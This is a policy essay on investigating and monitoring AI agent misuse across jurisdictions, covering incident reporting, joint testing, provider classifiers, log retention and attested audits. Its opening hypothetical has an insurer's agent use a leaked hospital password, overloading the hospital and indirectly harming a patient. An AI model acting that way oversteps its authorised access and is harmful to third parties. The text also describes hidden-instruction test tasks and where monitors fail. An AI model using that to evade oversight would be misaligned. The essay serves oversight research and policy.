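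Suppose that in February 2027 the Munich insurer and its sister companies in Chicago and Tokyo use the same agent for travel claims. A US provider runs the model for them in Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo. Customers of all three were treated at one hospital in Nairobi, and the agent needs their records. It finds a hospital password that an employee posted online by mistake, and uses it. The three companies' requests overload the hospital's computers. During the outage, a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient is badly hurt.

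Each region's logs show an agent that logged in with a valid password and fetched a few files. Only the hospital can see that all three companies logged in, and it doesn't know that they use the same model.

| Who holds records | What they hold | Whom they may have to tell | What they may send abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Nairobi | Login records and patient files | Kenya's data commissioner and the patients affected | Login records without patients' details; health data only with consent and safeguards |
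| Insurer in Munich | Tool calls, notes and encrypted reasoning | Bavaria's data protection authority, if this is a personal data breach | Technical records without personal data; claim files only under the GDPR's transfer rules |
| Sister company in Chicago | The same for its own claims | State authorities, depending on the data | Most records, apart from bulk data to countries of concern |
| Sister company in Tokyo | The same for its own claims | Japan's privacy authority, if this is a data leak | Personal data to the EU or UK fairly easily; elsewhere with consent or safeguards |
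| Model provider | Regional abuse logs, unless zero data retention applies, and the keys to the reasoning | The EU's AI Office, California, New York and Illinois, if the accident meets their definitions | What its contracts and each region's law allow |

None of these duties requires anyone to combine the three companies' records. The AI Office could order the provider to explain what happened in Frankfurt, but it might not know to ask about Tokyo.

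The law would still allow the most useful first step, which is for each company to send an evaluator a list with the time of each login, the model version, the type of tool call and a fingerprint of the password. The lists need not contain any claimant's or patient's data. Together with the hospital's login records, the three lists would show that the same model had used the same password in three regions.

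Finding out why the agent used the password would be harder. Its reasoning is stored in Munich, Chicago and Tokyo, in encrypted blocks that only the provider can read. The companies could ask the provider to decrypt them, but the readable text would probably include medical details. If the best evaluator were the UK's AI Security Institute, the Munich insurer could send it the text without standard contractual clauses, because the Commission has found British law adequate. The insurer would still need a legal basis for sharing the text, and should first remove anything the evaluator did not need. In this case privacy law would slow the investigation more than prevent it.

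The greater danger is that records will be deleted. If the hospital took five weeks to trace the three companies, abuse logs kept for the usual 30 days would be gone, and the insurers' own records might be the only ones left.

Meanwhile, the provider might have to write four reports. If each took a safety specialist 40 hours, the total would be 160 hours. If the authorities accepted one report and three five-hour supplements, the total would fall to 55 hours. These figures are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how much safety work duplicate reporting displaces. A developer with hundreds of specialists can probably spare the time. The extra work does more harm in the first few days, when the people who understand the fault best are also needed to stop the agent.

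### Separate data under common rules

Supporters of regional storage reply that separate data need not mean separate rules. The provider can use the same safeguards in Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo, and governments can agree on what counts as an incident, while the claim files stay where they are. Moving every file to Virginia would not make European and American law any more alike. This is a good reply, provided there is some way to link the regions when an accident happens.

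Mutual legal assistance can take months, but the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, offers a quicker first step. Police in one member country can ask another to preserve computer data while they prepare a formal request, and each member has a 24-hour contact point. This could save logs that would otherwise be deleted. However, the system is for criminal investigations, and the Nairobi accident may involve no crime, since nobody told the agent to use the password.

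Companies can act faster by sharing warnings voluntarily. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a group in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further signs of the group's activity with other companies and the authorities. But a company can choose what to share, and it has less reason to volunteer evidence of its own model's mistakes than evidence of a customer's crimes.

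A common incident report form would reduce duplicate reporting and make incidents easier to compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a voluntary framework for this in February 2025. The three American state laws also share a template, which should make it easier for a developer to reuse one report. Neither the framework nor the shared template obliges the EU's AI Office to accept the same report.

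The main official link between governments on AI testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was renamed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflected a narrower focus on the science of evaluation.

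The network has done useful work on testing models together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the network's third exercise, the first to focus on agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered 158 tasks and nine languages. In some tasks, a harmless-looking file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger, as a repair invoice sent to the Munich agent might. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their conduct, and people then checked the judgments. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which shows that a country without a large laboratory can contribute.

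Britain led the cybersecurity part of the International Network's third joint testing exercise. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

The exercise has limits as evidence of joint oversight. Its purpose was to improve testing methods, and the results were secondary. In the fraud and leakage tests, the tools only simulated their effects, which prevented accidents but made the tests less realistic. Seah and colleagues identify the models in those tests only by letter, so a regulator cannot use the published findings to demand a fix. Their list of participants does not include the United States.

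In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on the automated evaluation of language models. It advises evaluators on choosing tests, keeping logs and making results comparable, so it should help a regulator in one country interpret a test from another. The members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes these results and plans but mentions no arrangement for exchanging evidence after an incident.

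Such an arrangement would suit the Nairobi case. Kenya, Japan, the United States, the EU and Britain all belong to the network, and Britain's institute has experience with agents that attacked real systems. The members could agree on a short technical record without personal data, name a contact in each country, and ask providers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as one member reported an accident. Investigators would then need to move sensitive files only if the technical records did not explain the accident.

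The American role is uncertain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, so if the centre also stopped sharing its findings privately, the other members would have to get more of their evidence from the companies.

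## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot freely read the data

Regulators get much of their evidence about misuse from model providers, because a provider sees requests from thousands of customers. But several of the measures that protect the Munich claimant work by keeping her medical report from the provider's staff, and they would also protect a customer who was preparing a cyberattack. Engineering can reduce this conflict between privacy and oversight but has not removed it.

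### How providers watch for misuse

Most monitoring begins with classifiers, programs that score each prompt or answer for signs of a particular harm. A classifier can block an answer immediately and needs no stored data, but it usually scores one exchange at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from the company's security staff.

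To connect such conversations, providers store prompts and answers for a set period and look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar requests. This monitoring can also protect customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The Munich insurer, for example, would want to know if a thief used its account to write malicious software.

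Human reviewers then separate real misuse from false alarms, which are far more common. If 5 requests in a million are seriously harmful and classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of the rest, a million requests produce about 500 false flags and at most 5 correct ones. An insurer would probably cause more than its share of false flags, because accident files describe poisonings, explosions and suicide attempts. A reviewer could quickly see that such a file was harmless, but would have to read someone's medical history to do so.

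### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their content out of its usual 30-day abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes content only from those logs, so other features can still store data. Zero data retention also stops OpenAI from storing responses. Under both, OpenAI still checks requests automatically, collects account and usage data, and keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review it.

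If OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, its staff's access to the stored content depends on which retention policy replaces it. Under Private Retention, nobody reads the content unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires conversations with the company's strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days, whichever platform offers the model. A safety investigation or a legal duty can extend this period. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Customers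 can still get zero data retention for Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years.

Google Cloud's monitoring periods are longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Google documentation from May that set a standard period of 90 days and a 60-day period for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

Reviewers abroad may be able to see regional data. OpenAI's customers need approval for one of its abuse-monitoring controls before they can store data outside the United States, so regional storage often comes with less human review. But a European customer may be on Safety Retention, and OpenAI's residency commitment covers storage and inference but does not cover where reviewers are located. If a reviewer at the American parent company opened a flagged claim file from the European region, the EDPB would probably consider this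 a transfer.

Anthropic's own API stores data only in the United States. When a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon or Google, the retained data stay in that company's cloud, but Anthropic does not say in which country.

### Logs that the customer holds

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success". This is some evidence that Anthropic thought the rule necessary for safety, since it had a commercial reason to avoid it. Also in August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the customer holds the content. Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November, business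 customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers.

Under Anthropic's scheme, automated systems search the recent activity stored in the insurer's own cloud account for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any alerts to the insurer. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, the company does not offer human review of data in a customer's own storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

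This arrangement suits the Munich insurer, whose claims staff may already read the medical reports. It should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but it is much weaker if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, because they would be reviewing themselves. OpenAI's design is better in this case because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert, though not the content, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

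Both announcements leave open whether the automated systems can compare one customer's stored data with another's, which they would need to do to find a campaign spread over several customers.

Anthropic does not charge for its scheme, but the customer pays for storage and loses some features. Under the scheme, Anthropic does not accept new batch jobs or run its hosted agent sessions. If the customer manages its own encryption key, the strongest models also lose structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format. The insurer's agent might need rewriting to work without these features. Storing the logs in Frankfurt would not move inference to Europe.

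### Classifiers that run in the region

A provider can run a classifier beside the model, so that the claim file never leaves the region for a safety check. The classifier can detect a single harmful request and, with stored data, a pattern across requests within that region. A central team needs to see only its flags.

Classifiers work the same way wherever the machine is, so general measurements of them are a fair guide. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain forbidden answers. Classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that refused 0.05% of real traffic.

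The Munich insurer's agent sends each claim file 40 times, so handling 200 claims a day would take 8,000 calls. If claim files caused no more false alarms than ordinary traffic, the older classifiers would block about 30 of these calls and the newer ones about 4. The blocked calls would probably cluster in a few claims, because a file that triggers one false alarm may trigger more when it is sent again. A file that reports a poisoning, for example, could stop the same claim repeatedly, so the insurer should group flags by claim before anyone reviews them.

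The provider could look for campaigns spread over several regions by comparing counts of each kind of flag, without moving any prompts. This would show a rise in one category everywhere, but not whether the same people were behind it.

### Flags from protected hardware

Confidential computing places the classifier inside the sealed machine that decrypts the claim, and the machine releases only a flag. If there were 16 categories of harm and 4 levels of severity, each flag would have 64 possible values, or 6 bits of information. That is too little to reconstruct a medical report, although a flag for suicide risk could be sensitive if someone linked it to the claimant.

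The greater danger is that someone could change what the classifier looks for. A government could order the provider to add a category for a named person or a political group, and the classifier would then be used to search for them. When Apple planned in 2021 to check iPhone photos for known images of child abuse, critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

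An attestation can help show whether a classifier has changed, because a changed classifier has a different fingerprint. But the customer also needs to know what the approved version detects. Publishing a classifier in full could help people misuse the model, so it may be better for independent auditors to inspect it in private.

OpenAI's August announcement of its own scheme gave no detection rates and did not describe protected hardware. Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation could support safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because the provider cannot see the content it has flagged. OpenAI lets customers share content to clear up a mistake, but if the insurer refused to hand over a claimant's file, OpenAI would have to decide from the flag alone.

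Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the classifier did only a small share of the computation, even a 39% slowdown, which one small model showed in the tests of Nvidia's confidential mode, would add only a few per cent to the total time.

### Statistics about groups of requests

Providers can do some monitoring without reading any text. Ansari found that all four providers he studied count the tokens in each request. At 200 claims a day and 1.58 million input tokens per claim, the Munich agent would send about 316 million tokens daily. If the account suddenly sent a billion tokens overnight, the provider could suspect a stolen key. The provider would learn how busy the claims department was, but nothing about any claimant. It would not detect a thief this way if the thief stayed within the usual volume.

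*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built by Anthropic in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones. Analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide any individual. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, the system reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the company's rules.

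Clio shows that a provider can find a pattern across accounts without having people read every conversation. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare misuse, which may be the most dangerous kind. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts, which gives up some of that privacy. A model also has to read the conversations, so Clio would leave out a customer with zero data retention unless it summarised the conversations before deletion.

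### Audits that hardware can attest

Regulators also need to know whether a provider ran the safety test it reports. In an attested audit, a sealed machine runs a specified test on a model identified by its fingerprint and signs the result. The audit can keep the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. It can expose a false report or a model that fails the test, but it does not show how customers use the model.

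In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford built a prototype and ran common tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Commercial services have not reached this stage. None of the evaluation tools Ansari found at Amazon, Google and OpenAI cryptographically signed its results.

Mathematical proofs could replace trust in the hardware, but they are slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take about ten days even if each answer needed only one proof. Frontier models are much larger, and long answers need many runs, so protected hardware is more practical for now.

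An attested result applies only to the copy the auditor tested. The Munich insurer would have to check that the model answering its calls had the same fingerprint, and the provider would need a new audit after each update. If the test was poor, the result is unreliable even when it is signed.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways to govern AI while it is in use. He compared academic research with documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looked more briefly at Amazon's Bedrock.

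| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, output filters, jurisdiction-bounded inference |
| Near-term, about 2–3 years | 2 | Attestation of inference in protected hardware |
| Requires research, about 5–10 years | 2 | Mathematical proofs of inference |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in production, even if a regulator could not rely on it. The 15 include evaluation reports without signatures, for example. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five, giving the other two a more cautious rating. Statistical agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 on a measure that accounts for how far apart the ratings are, but only 0.53 on one that does not. The providers' documents date from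 22 May 2026, before either company announced its scheme for customer-held logs.

Jurisdiction-bounded inference, Ansari's term for inference residency, is one of the 15 mechanisms. His definition includes keeping audit logs in the jurisdiction, and he considers Google's version the most developed. He assessed each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model. Jurisdiction-bounded inference was adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two, and not applicable to the other six. According to a related entry, providers' records show which region accepted and routed a request, but not which chip processed it.

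Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the machines, the logs and the people who would report a problem. Governments worried about one another's use of AI would therefore need other sources of evidence, such as intelligence or inspections agreed by treaty. Monitoring can still be useful for commercial services, where the provider usually cooperates and most misusers have far fewer resources.

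### Five set-ups compared

The Munich insurer could combine some of these set-ups, for example by using a regional service with zero data retention and keeping the safety logs itself. The table treats each set-up separately and assumes the provider follows its own terms. "Inspected" means that an authority with the necessary legal power has someone to question and something to examine.

| Set-up | Who can read content | Who can spot one harmful request | Who can spot a pattern across customers | Who can be inspected |
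|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global service with ordinary logs | Customer; provider's authorised reviewers | Provider | Provider, while it keeps the logs | Provider and customer |
| Regional service with ordinary logs | Customer; authorised reviewers, perhaps abroad | Provider | Provider within the region; across regions if it may combine logs or flags | Provider, including its local data centre, and customer |
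| Zero data retention | Customer; provider's staff only under the exceptions | Provider's automatic classifiers | Provider, mainly from flags and usage figures | Provider, but with few old prompts to examine; customer's own records |
| Protected hardware | Customer, if the hardware and software work as intended | A classifier inside the sealed machine, if there is one | Provider, from the flags and usage figures it receives | Provider, its attested software and the customer |
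| Self-hosted open weights | Customer | Customer, if it installs a classifier | Nobody, unless customers share evidence | Customer; developer for the original model only |
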